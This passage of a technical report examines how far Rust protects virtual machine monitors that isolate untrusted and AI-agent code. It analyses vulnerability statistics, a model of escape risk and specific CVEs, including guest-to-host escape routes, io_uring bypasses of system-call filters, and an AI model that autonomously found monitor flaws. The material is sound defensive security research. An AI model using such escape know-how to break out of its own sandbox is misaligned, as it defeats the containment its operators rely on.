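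The project's test programs roughly show what a guest can reach. *AI Code Sandboxes* lists 18 fuzz targets, small programs that feed random input to one component at a time. Twelve test emulated devices, including several kinds of memory device, a watchdog timer and a virtual IOMMU, which controls which memory other devices can use. The others test the management interface, the code that loads the guest's kernel, an x86 instruction emulator and two disk-image formats. The project's automated checks compile these programs but do not run them.

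Disk formats show how a useful feature adds exposed code. In a raw image, sector *n* starts at byte 512 × *n* of the host file, so the monitor needs only one multiplication and a bounds check to find it. QCOW, a format from QEMU, lets the file start small and grow as the guest writes, and the file may refer to a second file that holds the original contents. The monitor has to follow tables stored in the image to find a sector. When the guest writes new data, the monitor may also have to allocate space and update the tables in the right order. A mistake could give a guest the wrong data, or the wrong file, without breaking any of Rust's memory rules.

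Adding and removing devices while the guest runs creates a different problem. If a device lasts as long as the virtual machine, the monitor can free its memory at the end, when nothing is using it. If the guest or the operator can remove a disk while it is in use, the monitor has to handle unfinished requests. Safe Rust tracks such memory lifetimes well, as long as only Rust code uses the memory.

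Rust's compiler cannot check every use of a buffer in asynchronous disk access, because the host kernel also uses the buffer. Cloud Hypervisor 0.11.0 made io_uring, a Linux interface for asynchronous I/O, the default for disks on hosts that support it, according to its *release notes*. The use-after-free that *AI Code Sandboxes* lists for Cloud Hypervisor is in its asynchronous disk code.

io_uring also makes counts of system calls harder to interpret. In the tests that showed 13 different calls for Firecracker, Cloud Hypervisor made only five for the trivial program and eight for the data-analysis job. It would be a mistake to conclude that it exposes less of the kernel. A program can queue many operations through io_uring with very few calls, and a single permitted call gives access to all the kinds of operation the interface supports.

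In the arrakis installation, Cloud Hypervisor had filters on 32 of its 33 threads, but not on its main thread. Threads in one process share memory, so an attacker who corrupts memory from a filtered thread might be able to influence the unfiltered one.

### crosvm, OpenVMM and the shared libraries

crosvm takes privilege separation further than Firecracker does. According to crosvm's documentation, each virtual device can run in a process of its own. A further page from crosvm lists the restrictions on those processes, which include a system-call filter, separate views of the file system and network, and a limit on open files. An attacker who breaks the sound device then gets that device's process, and needs another bug to reach the rest of the monitor. The library that sets up these restrictions is written in C, with a Rust wrapper around it.

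Microsoft's open-source Rust monitor, OpenVMM, shares much of its code with OpenHCL, which, unusually, runs inside the virtual machine at a higher privilege level than the guest's operating system. OpenHCL emulates devices for that one guest, and Microsoft's hypervisor isolates both from the rest of the computer. A guest that takes over OpenHCL should therefore control little beyond its own virtual machine, although it can then attack the hypervisor through any extra interfaces OpenHCL has. This design limits the damage from a bug in the device code, again by means that have little to do with Rust.

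Many Rust monitors share code. Firecracker inherited some from crosvm, and the rust-vmm project was set up to provide common libraries so that developers would not have to keep rewriting the same parts. Cloud Hypervisor builds on these libraries, according to its project description. They include the guest-memory library, where a single flaw could affect every monitor that uses it. Companies that run different monitors may therefore have less diverse code than they think. A fix protects an operator only after the monitor's developers adopt it and the operator installs the update.

 

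### Sizes and users

Amazon Science reported in 2020 that QEMU, the C monitor these projects set out to improve on, had more than 1.4 million lines of code. Scholz puts the figure at nearly 2 million in *Firecracker vs QEMU*, an undated comparison on E2B's website.

| Monitor | Language | Lines of code | Devices the monitor imitates | Hypervisor beneath | Users include |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
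| Firecracker | Rust | 50,000 (2020); 85,000 (2026) | 6 (undated list) | KVM | AWS Lambda and Fargate, E2B, Vercel Sandbox |
| Cloud Hypervisor | Rust | – | At least 12 (2026) | KVM or Microsoft's hypervisor | arrakis |
| crosvm | Rust | – | Many, with a process for each if wanted | KVM and several others | ChromeOS |
| QEMU | C | Over 1.4 million (2020); nearly 2 million (undated) | A very wide range, including old hardware | KVM, or none when it emulates the processor | General desktop and server use |

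Firecracker's use is the most heavily documented. Agache and colleagues reported in 2020 that it was handling trillions of requests a month for Lambda and Fargate, Amazon's services for running customers' functions and containers. Aurora DSQL now runs each active database transaction in its own microVM, and Amazon's AgentCore does the same for each AI agent session.

Vercel (2026) also sells isolation for agents' code, running each sandbox in a Firecracker microVM on servers rented from Amazon. It assumes the same threat model that applies here, in which the code inside is hostile and fully controls the guest kernel. The microVM also has a container inside it, but Vercel treats this as a convenience for developers and does not rely on it for security. Vercel also runs a firewall on the host as a security measure, because an agent with unrestricted network access can do harm without escaping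 the sandbox.

### Separating Rust from everything else that changed

Firecracker differs from QEMU in its language, its size, its devices and the privileges it runs with. People tend to credit these differences together for its security. Weissman and colleagues write that Firecracker's small Rust code base leads people to assume it is very secure. MIT's notes cite memory safety and the 50,000 lines of code together, and conclude that buffer overflows are unlikely. Memory safety and small size are both sensible reasons, but a good security record would not show how much each had contributed.

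Size alone could explain much of the difference in reported flaws between QEMU and Firecracker. In 2020, QEMU had 1.4 million lines of code and Firecracker had 50,000, so if both had the same number of bugs per line, QEMU would have had 28 times as many bugs. The real advantage from size is probably smaller, since much of QEMU's code supports processors and devices that a particular guest never uses. Even so, a version of Firecracker written in C would very likely have had far fewer reported flaws than QEMU.

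The old QEMU flaws were in its floppy-disk controller, Cirrus graphics card and NE2000 network card. Firecracker has none of these devices, so its guests would have been safe from all three bugs even if its developers had written it entirely in C.

Dropping a monitor's privileges makes it less likely that one bug leads to control of the host, but it does not prevent bugs in the monitor. If researchers count only complete escapes, a well-jailed monitor will therefore look better than a badly jailed one with identical code.

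The kinds of flaw are more informative than the total. Removing a device removes both its memory errors and its logic bugs, whereas Rust should mainly reduce memory errors. If Rust contributes much to these monitors' security, memory errors should make up a smaller share of their flaws than in comparable C monitors. But each monitor has only a handful of published flaws, so one or two discoveries could change that share considerably.

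It would help to compare monitors that differ in fewer respects. QEMU's *‘microvm’ virtual platform (microvm)* describes a machine type inspired by Firecracker. It has no PCI and allows up to eight virtio devices. Comparing microvm with Firecracker would better isolate the effect of the language, because the guest sees a similarly short list of devices in both. Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor are both written in Rust, so comparing them would help show the effect of their different features.

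Both comparisons are imperfect. The microvm machine type still shares code and developers with the rest of QEMU, and attackers and researchers do not give every monitor the same attention. Firecracker protects some of Amazon's most important services, so Amazon has strong reasons to pay for reviews that a smaller project could not afford.

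## What counts of vulnerabilities show

Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor have too few published flaws to show how much Rust contributes to their security. Larger projects have published hundreds, and some have sorted theirs by cause. Counts by Microsoft and by Google's browser engineers popularized the figure that about 70% of security vulnerabilities in C and C++ software are memory errors, but the two counts measured different things.

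### The origins of the 70% figure

Microsoft's *A proactive approach to more secure code* (2019) reports that about 70% of the vulnerabilities to which the company assigns a CVE (a public identifier for one reported flaw) each year are memory-safety problems. The company blames mistakes in its C and C++ code. It gives no severity threshold, so the count presumably mixes serious and minor flaws. The number comes from a conference talk by Matt Miller, a Microsoft engineer, and Slashdot's *Microsoft*, a digest of the press coverage, says it covered the previous 12 years. In a second post, Microsoft (2019) says the share stayed this high despite intense code review, training and automatic analysis of source code.

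Chromium's *Memory safety* describes the other count, from 2020. Engineers at Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, looked at 912 security bugs since 2015 that they had rated high or critical and that affected the version ordinary users run. Around 70% were mistakes with C or C++ pointers, and half of those were use-after-free errors.

| | Microsoft | Chromium |
|---|---|---|
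| Published | 2019 | 2020 |
| What it counted | Vulnerabilities with a CVE | Security bugs in the ordinary users' version |
| Period | About 12 years | From 2015 |
| Severity | No stated threshold | High or critical |
| Language of the memory errors | C and C++ | C and C++ |

The close agreement is partly a coincidence. Memory errors tend to be severe, so Chromium's share would probably be lower if its count included minor bugs.

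Both counts also cover only flaws that somebody found. Fuzzers, which test programs with random input, look for crashes, so they are much better at finding memory errors than logic bugs, which may show no visible symptoms. The 70% may therefore overstate the share of memory errors among all flaws in the code. The figure also depends on which bugs count as memory-safety bugs. Slashdot's digest includes race conditions and stack exhaustion, and safe Rust does not prevent either in general. If Microsoft used a similarly broad definition, rewriting its code in Rust would have removed somewhat less than 70% of its vulnerabilities.

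### Android's falling share and falling number

These figures are old, and Google has much newer data for Android. Around 2019 the Android team began writing more of its new code in memory-safe languages. According to Google, memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024. Vander Stoep reports that in 2025 they fell below 20% for the first time. Android's data cover code in Java and Kotlin, both memory-safe, as well as C, C++ and Rust.

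The share of vulnerabilities that are memory errors can fall even when the number of memory errors does not. Suppose a project fixes 70 memory errors and 30 other flaws in one year, then 70 memory errors and 280 other flaws in the next. The share drops from 70% to 20%, but the number of memory errors stays the same.

The number of memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android fell. Google's *Memory Safe Languages in Android 13* (2022) gives annual figures for the flaws in Android's security bulletins, which cover high and critical severity. Google later published a projection for 2024. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

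| Year | Memory errors | Share of all flaws | Other flaws (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 223 | 76% | 70 |
| 2022 | 85 | 36% | 150 |
| 2024 | 36 (projected from 27 by September) | 24% | 114 |

The number of flaws other than memory errors roughly doubled between 2019 and 2022, so the total fell much less than the number of memory errors. Google argues that the remaining flaws were less dangerous. In 2022, memory errors were 36% of the flaws in the bulletins, but 86% of the critical ones and 89% of the remotely exploitable ones.

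People reported unusually many flaws of all kinds in 2023, so the number of memory errors rose slightly while their share of the total continued to fall.

Google acknowledges that correlation does not prove that the change of language caused the decline. Over the same years it also introduced a hardened memory allocator and did more fuzzing, among other measures. Google argues that other projects with the same tools saw no comparable shift. This seems a fair point, although it gives no figures for those projects.

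The number fell quickly even though most of Android's code was still in C and C++. Google's explanation is that most vulnerabilities are in new or recently changed code, because people gradually find and fix those in old code. It calculates that five-year-old code has 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. A project that stops adding C++ therefore benefits long before it has replaced its existing C++ code.

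That calculation assumes that flaws disappear at a steady rate, but the rate depends on who or what is searching for them. The 7.4 figure corresponds to an average lifetime of 2.5 years, which would leave only about one flaw in 49,000 undiscovered after 27 years. Yet Carlini and colleagues' model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. One old flaw doesn't refute an average, but estimates from years when only people and fuzzers were searching may understate how many flaws remain in mature C code such as KVM.

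AI has since made the counts harder to compare. Android's November 2026 bulletin fixed 216 flaws, up from 25 in October, according to 窓の杜's *2026年11月のAndroidセキュリティ情報、216件の脆弱性* (2026), a Japanese news report. The report does not break them down by cause. If 20% were memory errors, that would be 43 in one month, more than Google projected for all of 2024. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that monthly disclosures across the industry rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. The number of flaws in software is very unlikely to have doubled in that time. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is changing how fast people discover flaws and which types they find.

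### The flaws that attackers use

Counts of flaws used in real attacks should be more relevant to isolation than counts of all reported flaws. In 2024 Google estimated that 75% of the CVEs used in zero-day exploits, which attack a flaw before its developer has released a fix, were memory-safety flaws. The estimate was internal, and Google did not publish its method.

A newer count is far lower. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) tracked 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 and attributed roughly 35% to memory errors. Both counts come from Google, but their methods may differ, so the two figures do not establish that the share fell from 75% to 35%.

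The mix of targets probably explains part of the gap. Of the 90 zero-days, 43 were in business products, a record, and about half of those were in security and networking products. Attackers can often take over such a product by injecting a command into a web request, without corrupting memory. Charrier and colleagues found that use-after-free errors were still one of the main ways attackers got into browsers and operating-system kernels. A monitor or hypervisor has more in common with a kernel than with a web-facing appliance, so 35% is probably too low for isolation software. Attackers who face a monitor with few memory errors will probably put more effort into its logic bugs.

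### One near-miss in five million lines

Flaws per line of code allow a more direct comparison between languages. Vander Stoep estimates that Android's C and C++ code has historically had about 1,000 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines. In roughly 5 million lines of Rust, the Android team had found one such vulnerability, or 0.2 per million lines. He calls this a more than 1,000-fold reduction, and the ratio of the two rates is 5,000.

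The one flaw was a buffer overflow in the unsafe Rust of CrabbyAVIF, a library for AVIF images. The team found it before any public release but gave it a CVE so that the fix would get priority. Android's default memory allocator, Scudo, had placed inaccessible guard pages around the buffer. The overflow ran into one of them and crashed the program, so the flaw was impossible to exploit on devices with Scudo. That protection would have worked equally well for C, and a Rust monitor gets it only if its allocator does something similar.

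The ratio depends on a single flaw, but it stays large even after allowing for chance. Given one observed flaw, a 95% confidence interval for the expected number runs from about 0.03 to 5.6. The upper end would mean 1.1 flaws per million lines, still about 900 times lower than the figure for C and C++.

The age of the code matters more. The C and C++ figure includes flaws found over many years, while most of the Rust is new. Android had about 1.5 million lines of Rust in 2022, so at least 70% of today's 5 million arrived within about three years. If flaws last 2.5 years on average before discovery, a third are found in the first year and 55% within two years. Even if all the Rust were only a year old, the true number of flaws would be about three times the number found, which would reduce the factor of 900 to about 300. Subtle errors in unsafe Rust may take longer to find than ordinary C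 errors, and the correction should then be larger.

The two bodies of code also do different jobs. Google's 2022 post gave a density of more than one vulnerability per thousand lines for "many" of Android's C and C++ components, with media, Bluetooth and NFC (short-range radio) as examples. These components handle complicated, untrusted input, and many researchers examine them. Android's Rust code also includes some sensitive components, such as the cryptographic key store and part of the virtualization system. If comparable C++ code had a tenth of the stated density, the ratio would fall from 300 to 30.

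The factor of 1,000 is uncertain, but the difference remains very large even when all three adjustments go against Rust. Some of the difference may come from better tools and habits in recent projects. The best test would compare vulnerabilities in new Rust and new C++ code from the same developers. Vander Stoep makes this comparison for review times and rollbacks, but not for vulnerabilities.

About 4% of Android's Rust, roughly 200,000 lines, is inside `unsafe` blocks. If those lines were as dangerous as C, they should contain about 200 memory errors. Even if the true density for C were a tenth of the stated one and people had found only a third of the errors, the expected number found would be about seven, and the chance of finding one or none would be around 1%. Vander Stoep's conclusion that unsafe Rust is much safer than C therefore looks sound for Android.

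It is less clear that a monitor will do as well as Android. Much of a monitor's unsafe code handles guest memory, which an attacker may control, and few Android components have to share memory with an attacker. Firecracker has had at least one out-of-bounds write in about 85,000 lines, or about 12 per million lines. That is about 60 times the density in Android's Rust code and about one-eightieth of the density in its C and C++ code. The comparison with Android's Rust is very rough because it rests on one event on each side.

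### Counts for QEMU and gaps for KVM

The 70% figure comes from an operating-system company and a browser. The most useful recent count for a monitor written in C is in *Breaking Isolation* (Pan, Tao and colleagues, 2025), which classifies 134 QEMU vulnerabilities from 2019 to 2024 by cause and records which ones let an attacker corrupt memory.

| Cause | Vulnerabilities | Of which corrupt memory |
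|---|---|---|
| Out-of-bounds write | 30 | 30 |
| Use-after-free | 15 | 13 |
| Out-of-bounds read | 14 | 0 |
| Integer overflow | 7 | 6 |
| Uninitialized variable | 1 | 1 |
| Information leak | 13 | 0 |
| Logic bugs, crashes and others | 54 | 0 |
| Total | 134 | 50 |

Out-of-bounds accesses and use-after-free errors make up 44% of the total. Adding integer overflows and the uninitialized variable brings the share to 50%, well short of 70%.

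The share of QEMU escapes that Rust could prevent is probably between 50% and 84%. Memory errors and integer overflows account for 67 of the 134 flaws, or 50%, but the largest category combines logic bugs with crashes, and a crash is not an escape. If none of the 54 flaws in that category could lead to an escape, the share would be 67 of the remaining 80, or 84%. Some of the 54 may well be serious logic bugs, which would lower that figure. The share could be higher if some of the information leaks were also memory errors.

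The last column is more encouraging for Rust, because all 50 flaws that corrupt memory have causes that safe Rust either rules out or usually turns into an error or a panic. A monitor written in safe Rust would probably still have many of the other flaws, and some of the memory errors would become crashes.

These numbers cover QEMU with its full range of devices. Pan and colleagues' table does not separate the devices that Firecracker also has from those it omits, so the mix of vulnerabilities in a minimal monitor could differ.

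Comparable recent counts are hard to find for KVM or for Xen, another widely used hypervisor. This gap is serious because a Rust monitor still depends on the hypervisor beneath it. Pan and colleagues' results may not apply to hypervisors, which do different work from monitors. A hypervisor has to follow the processor's complicated rules on privileges and memory translation, and a programmer can misread those rules in any language.

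*NecoFuzz* (2025) presents a fuzzer for nested virtualization, in which a guest runs virtual machines of its own. The fuzzer found six new vulnerabilities, two of them in KVM. One was a flaw in how KVM handles a virtual machine's state, and the other was in how it handles page tables, the structures that translate a guest's addresses. In the first, KVM used a processor setting without checking it and so mismanaged page tables. A tool that detects undefined behaviour exposed this flaw, so one of Rust's run-time checks might have stopped it. But the underlying mistake was about how the processor works, which Rust's compiler does not check. Two flaws from a tool aimed at one feature cannot establish what share of KVM's vulnerabilities are memory errors.

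### What a 70% cut does to the chance of an escape

If Rust removed 70% of the exploitable bugs in a monitor, the risk might not fall by 70%, because an attacker needs only one bug. The reduction in risk depends on how many bugs there were to begin with.

Suppose that the exploitable bugs within a guest's reach follow a Poisson distribution, a common model for the number of independent rare events, with mean *m*. The chance that there are none is e^(−m), so the chance that at least one exists is:

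P = 1 − e^(−m)

Removing 70% of the bugs reduces the mean to 0.3*m*. The table also shows cuts of 50%, the low estimate for QEMU, and 90%.

| Mean number of bugs | Chance of at least one | After a 50% cut | After a 70% cut | After a 90% cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.995% | 99.3% | 95% | 63% |
| 3 | 95% | 78% | 59% | 26% |
| 1 | 63% | 39% | 26% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 5% | 3% | 1% |

With a mean of 10 exploitable bugs, removing 70% of them still leaves an attacker about three ways in, which is more than enough. A monitor with a mean of 1 often has just one bug or none, and if it has one, the cut will usually remove it. When the mean is much smaller than 1, the chance that the monitor has any exploitable bug is almost equal to the mean, so removing 70% of the bugs removes nearly 70% of the risk.

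The bugs that Rust leaves are a good reason to combine it with a short list of devices. Starting from a mean of 10 exploitable bugs, Rust alone would leave a 95% chance that at least one exists. Removing nine-tenths of the exposed code without changing the language would leave a 63% chance, if the bugs were evenly spread. Doing both would leave a 26% chance. But nobody knows the mean for Firecracker or any other monitor, and published flaws are a poor guide to it because developers have already fixed them.

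The model assumes that the attacker has every bug that exists, which ignores the effort of searching. If an attacker finds each bug with probability *p*, the mean number found is *p* times *m*. When *m* is ten and the attacker finds one bug in ten, the 70% cut lowers the chance of finding at least one from 63% to 26%. For an attacker who finds every bug, the same cut lowers it only from 99.995% to 95%. Better AI search therefore raises the risk and also makes a fixed percentage cut less useful. Developers can run the same search first and reduce *m*, but a fix helps only operators who install it. Greig reports 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025. Google's researchers attribute the increase mainly to rapid attacks on selected high-risk flaws, rather than to a surge in new zero-days.

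The model also leaves out severity, counting every exploitable bug as equally useful. Android's 2022 figures suggest that memory errors are more dangerous than the average flaw, so removing them may reduce the danger by more than it reduces the number of flaws. The flaws that AI finds are often serious too. Markovic (2026) reports in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* that half of them let an attacker run code remotely.

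Many attacks also need a chain of several bugs. A guest that takes over a well-jailed monitor still needs a bug in the host kernel to escape. If each layer has a mean of 1 bug and the bugs are independent, the chance that both layers have at least one is 40%, and cutting the monitor's bugs by 70% lowers it to 16%. If the kernel code that the captured monitor can reach has a mean of 10 bugs, the kernel is almost no obstacle. The model also leaves out escapes that combine bugs that are harmless alone.

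A guest can bypass the monitor by exploiting a bug in KVM. Suppose the monitor and KVM each have, on average, one bug that allows a direct escape. Together they average two such bugs, and the chance that at least one exists is 86%. Removing 70% of the monitor's bugs lowers that chance only to 73%, and removing all of them lowers it only to 63%.

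## Flaws reported in Rust monitors

A project that fixes a security flaw usually publishes an advisory describing the flaw and listing the affected versions. Most advisories carry a CVE identifier. As of 20 May 2026, *AI Code Sandboxes* counted five identifiers for Firecracker and three for Cloud Hypervisor. Four of the eight appeared between late January and mid-May 2026.

The table classifies six of the flaws reported in Rust monitors, along with one in a rust-vmm library. It omits an early Firecracker flaw that could disrupt service only inside a microVM, and a Cloud Hypervisor flaw from before May 2024.

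| Flaw | Component | Kind of bug | Would purely safe Rust stop it? | Who can trigger it | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2019-18960 | Firecracker's vsock channel | Out-of-bounds read and write | Yes | Guest | Monitor crash, perhaps control of the monitor |
| CVE-2020-27174 | Firecracker's serial console | Resource exhaustion | No | Anyone who can send data to the monitor's standard input | Less memory for other guests |
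| CVE-2023-50711 | vmm-sys-util, a rust-vmm library | Out-of-bounds write | Yes | Local attacker | Corrupted memory in a program that uses the library |
| CVE-2026-1386 | Firecracker's jailer | Logic bug (follows a link) | No | Local host user | Overwritten host files |
| CVE-2026-27211 | Cloud Hypervisor's disk-format detection | Logic bug (trusts guest data) | No | Guest that can write to its disk | Guest reads host files |
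| CVE-2026-5747 | Firecracker's optional PCI transport | Out-of-bounds write | Yes | Guest administrator | Monitor crash, perhaps control of the monitor |
| CVE-2026-45782 | Cloud Hypervisor's asynchronous disk code | Use-after-free | Only if the kernel did not share the buffer | Guest | Control of the monitor |

A "yes" in the fourth column implies that unsafe code was involved, because the compiler or a run-time check would otherwise have prevented the bad access.

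The console flaw is a simple example of a bug that Rust permits. Firecracker placed no limit on how much data it stored from its standard input (Iordache, 2020, *CVE-2020-27174*). If the operator had given an untrusted user access to that input and had not limited Firecracker's memory, the user could exhaust the host's memory by sending data fast enough. The guest's own output could not trigger the flaw.

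GCVE, a vulnerability database, classes the library flaw as a low-impact out-of-bounds write. A flaw in a shared library can affect any software that uses it. Fedora (2024), which includes Firecracker in its Linux distribution, had to update the copy of the library in its Firecracker package.

### Two writes past the end of a checked area

Firecracker's 2019 flaw in vsock, the direct channel between guest and host, closely resembles the disk read that runs past the end of guest memory. *CVE-2019-18960* (sandreim, 2019) attributes the flaw to a logical error in how Firecracker checked the bounds of descriptors. A guest could therefore read and write the monitor's memory just past the end of a region of guest memory. Reads could cover 64 KiB, and writes could cover more, probably between a few hundred KiB and a few MiB, depending on a host kernel setting.

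The flaw would usually cause a crash, but Firecracker's maintainers could not rule out that a guest might run its own code in the monitor. They said the jailer would then limit the damage. The flaw affected only versions 0.18.0 and 0.19.0, and only when both the guest and the host were using the channel.

The 2026 flaw was in newer code, Firecracker's PCI support. Before a driver switches on a virtio device, it tells the monitor how many entries each queue has. That number should then stay fixed, but the PCI code let the guest change it while the device was running. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026), a guest user with administrator rights could use this to crash the monitor or possibly run code on the host.

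The monitor probably checks a queue's position and size when the device starts and relies on that check afterwards. If the size later grows, the monitor treats memory beyond the checked area as part of the queue. The mistake would then be in the code that accepts the new size, which could be entirely safe Rust, while the bad write happens in unsafe code elsewhere.

NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, also lists division by zero as one of the flaw's weaknesses. A queue size of zero could cause that, and Rust panics on division by zero. If this reading is right, the same mistake let the guest only crash its own monitor where a run-time check applied, but corrupt memory where unsafe code relied on the size.

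QEMU, which is written in C, had a similar flaw, CVE-2026-50626. According to *virtio*, the note accompanying QEMU's fix, QEMU allocated a table for the default number of queue entries but let the guest choose a larger number, so the guest could cause reads and writes past the end of the table. A direct translation into safe Rust would have panicked instead, because the table was in the monitor's own memory. Rust gives less protection for the queue itself, which is in guest memory.

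AWS says that running code on the host would take additional conditions, such as a custom guest kernel or particular snapshot settings. Operators who let customers supply their own kernels already allow the first of these. The flaw is in Firecracker's optional PCI transport, which operators can enable for better performance. The default transport does not have it, and AWS reported that none of its services were affected. Operators using PCI could switch back to the default, but AWS warned that this might slow down disk and network access.

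### The flaw that Mythos Preview found

AWS published its bulletin on CVE-2026-5747 on 7 April 2026 and thanked Anthropic for reporting the flaw. On the same day, Carlini and colleagues described an out-of-bounds write that Claude Mythos Preview had found in an unnamed memory-safe monitor. The two flaws look alike, since each lets a malicious guest write out of bounds and crash the monitor, but makes it difficult to go further and run code on the host.

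No public statement confirms that the flaw Carlini and colleagues described is the one in the AWS bulletin. They wrote that their flaw was still unpatched, whereas AWS announced a fix in its bulletin. This suggests that the flaws are different, but the researchers may have written that passage before the bulletin came out. They also did not say that the monitor was written in Rust, and their explanation of how memory-safe programs can go wrong mentions Java and Python too.

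Carlini and colleagues published a hash of their report, a short fingerprint that readers can use to check the document once it is out. They promised to release the report within 135 days of notifying the developers. Anthropic still did not name the monitor in a July 2026 version of the post. Its disclosure dashboard of 2 November lists CVE-2026-5747 among the flaws that Claude models found, but does not specify which model or mention the April finding. The dashboard also uses a different hash function, so outsiders cannot match its fingerprints to the one in the post without the document.

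Firecracker is the only virtual machine monitor among the dashboard's published CVE records, which makes it more likely that the two flaws are the same. If they are different, a second serious memory error existed in a monitor in production use in 2026, and that monitor's users may not know whether they were affected.

The search needed little human help. Carlini and colleagues put a project's source code in an isolated container and had the model rate each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain interesting bugs. They started separate agents on different files, beginning with the highest-rated, and asked each to find a vulnerability. A final agent checked whether each reported bug was real and important.

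The model failed to turn the flaw into a working exploit, but this is only modestly reassuring. In the Linux kernel, the model combined flaws that let it read memory with flaws that let it write to memory, and Carlini and colleagues think the monitor's flaw could conceivably be combined with others in the same way.

They also distinguish defences that make an attack tedious from those that put up a hard barrier, such as address randomization. They expect the first kind to weaken considerably, because a model can work through tedious steps quickly. On that view, a Rust monitor's remaining memory errors are much harder to exploit if the monitor leaks no addresses. But the result comes from one model in early 2026, so it doesn't establish what a stronger one could do.

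### A buffer that the kernel was still using

CVE-2026-45782 is a use-after-free in Cloud Hypervisor's asynchronous disk access. When the kernel reports that a request is finished, the monitor frees any temporary buffer it created for that request.

The flaw was in how the monitor matched the kernel's reports of finished requests to the requests themselves. According to NVD, a guest could submit two requests that used the same number for their first descriptor. If the kernel finished the second request before the first, the monitor freed a buffer that the kernel was still reading or writing.

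The borrow checker could not detect this, as with any buffer that the kernel shares. The monitor could have avoided the confusion by rejecting a number already in use or by assigning its own numbers, but the borrowing rules do not require either.

OSV's *CVE-2026-45782* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 8.9 out of 10. The flaw affected every version from 21.0 until the fix in 51.2. *AI Code Sandboxes* reports that the default configuration was affected and quotes the project's advisory, which says an attacker could escalate the flaw to "a full guest-to-host (VM) escape". The paper still labels the escape "potential", its term for cases where nobody has published a complete exploit.

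Demi Marie Obenour of the Qubes OS security team, who reported the flaw, thought it pointed to a wider problem in the code. Obenour, in *[PATCH] tools*, proposed that Spectrum, an operating system that isolates programs in virtual machines, use synchronous disk access where speed is not a concern. Obenour called the asynchronous code "far too subtle" and noted that even its top-level interfaces were unsafe, so a bug in the disk device could cause undefined behaviour.

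According to Obenour, even the synchronous version, which is easier to reason about, lets safe code cause undefined behaviour. The wrapper therefore does not meet the condition that RustBelt's theorem places on unsafe libraries, which must remain safe whatever their safe callers do.

Synchronous access removes this hazard because the monitor waits for the kernel to finish before doing anything else with the buffer, but it is slower. This flaw and CVE-2026-5747 were both in code that improves disk or network performance, and operators could avoid either one by accepting slower access.

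### A guess about a disk's format

CVE-2026-27211 let a Cloud Hypervisor guest read files on the host without corrupting any memory. The monitor could detect a disk image's format by examining the start of the file. A raw image contains the same bytes as the guest's disk, so the guest controls the start of the file.

A guest could make its raw disk look like a QCOW image, a QEMU format in which one file can refer to another for its original contents. NVD's *CVE-2026-27211 Detail* explains that the monitor would then open the host file the guest had named and present its contents as part of the disk. The monitor checked the format again whenever the guest restarted, and a guest can restart itself, so the attack required no action by the operator.

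All of this is valid Rust. The monitor read bytes it was allowed to read, parsed them correctly as QCOW and opened a file that the host kernel let it open. The error was to detect the disk's format from data the guest controlled, which let the guest decide how the monitor interpreted the disk. Detection was only a convenience, because an operator who creates a disk image already knows its format and can state it in the configuration.

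The flaw let a guest read only files that the monitor itself had permission to read. The guest might find nothing of value if the monitor was confined to a nearly empty directory. If the monitor ran as root, however, the guest could read passwords and private keys, and perhaps use them to take control of the host. Exploiting the flaw also required a disk image that the guest could write to or that came from an untrusted source.

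Cloud Hypervisor versions 34.0 to 50.0 had the flaw, and version 50.1 fixed it. NVD recommends restricting the monitor's privileges and turning on Landlock, a Linux feature that limits which files a process can open. MITRE's *Cloud Hypervisor* (2026), the official CVE record, includes an assessment from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which knew of no exploitation as of 25 February 2026.

For an attacker, this bug has clear advantages over the memory errors. It behaves the same way every time, and address randomization does not stop it because it does not depend on where anything is in memory. Many attackers would prefer it to an out-of-bounds write they could not exploit, although it does not strictly count as an escape until the guest uses what it has read to control the host.

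### Links in the jailer's directory

CVE-2026-1386 is a flaw in the jailer, the program that prepares Firecracker's restricted environment. When the jailer starts, it uses administrator rights to copy files into a directory set aside for the monitor. According to AWS, a user on the host who could already write to that directory could leave a symbolic link there (a file that redirects any program opening it to another path), and the jailer would follow the link and overwrite a file elsewhere on the host.

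*AI Code Sandboxes* classifies this flaw as an escape, which seems too strong. The attacker must already have an account on the host, and a guest cannot reach the directory from inside its virtual machine. In principle, the flaw could help a guest that had already taken over a monitor and could write to the monitor's directory, but only if the operator ran the jailer on that directory again.

AWS says its own services were safe because it restricts access to the host and the jailer's folder. Other operators could protect themselves by giving only trusted users access to the folder. The flaw affected version 1.14.0 and versions 1.13.1 and earlier, and *AI Code Sandboxes* gives its severity as 6.0.

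The jailer had another flaw of this type, but only on ARM processors. antiTree (2026) explains in *Firecracker, io_uring and validating layers of defense* that the jailer wrote information about the processor to a file and then made the unprivileged account the file's owner. The jailer did not check at either step whether a link had redirected it to a different file.

The code that changes the owner is in an `unsafe` block because it calls a C function. In a comment, the programmer justifies the call by noting that the path ends in a zero byte, as C requires. The comment is correct and memory safety requires nothing more, so a review that looked only for memory errors would have passed this line. But the zero byte doesn't ensure that the path leads to the right file.

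antiTree did not find a way to break out using this flaw, but did question one of the defences behind it. Firecracker's system-call filter permits io_uring, which an optional disk mode uses. antiTree argues that a captured monitor could use io_uring to request file operations that the filter would block as ordinary calls. Firecracker also places restrictions on io_uring itself, although antiTree doubts that they help against this class of flaw. The separate directory and unprivileged account would still limit the attacker, but the filter may add less protection than the maintainers suggested in 2019.

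### Flaws in the software around a monitor

Operators rarely run a monitor by itself. Kata Containers, for example, runs containers inside virtual machines and can use Cloud Hypervisor or QEMU as the monitor. Two flaws in Kata Containers from 2026 had very different consequences.

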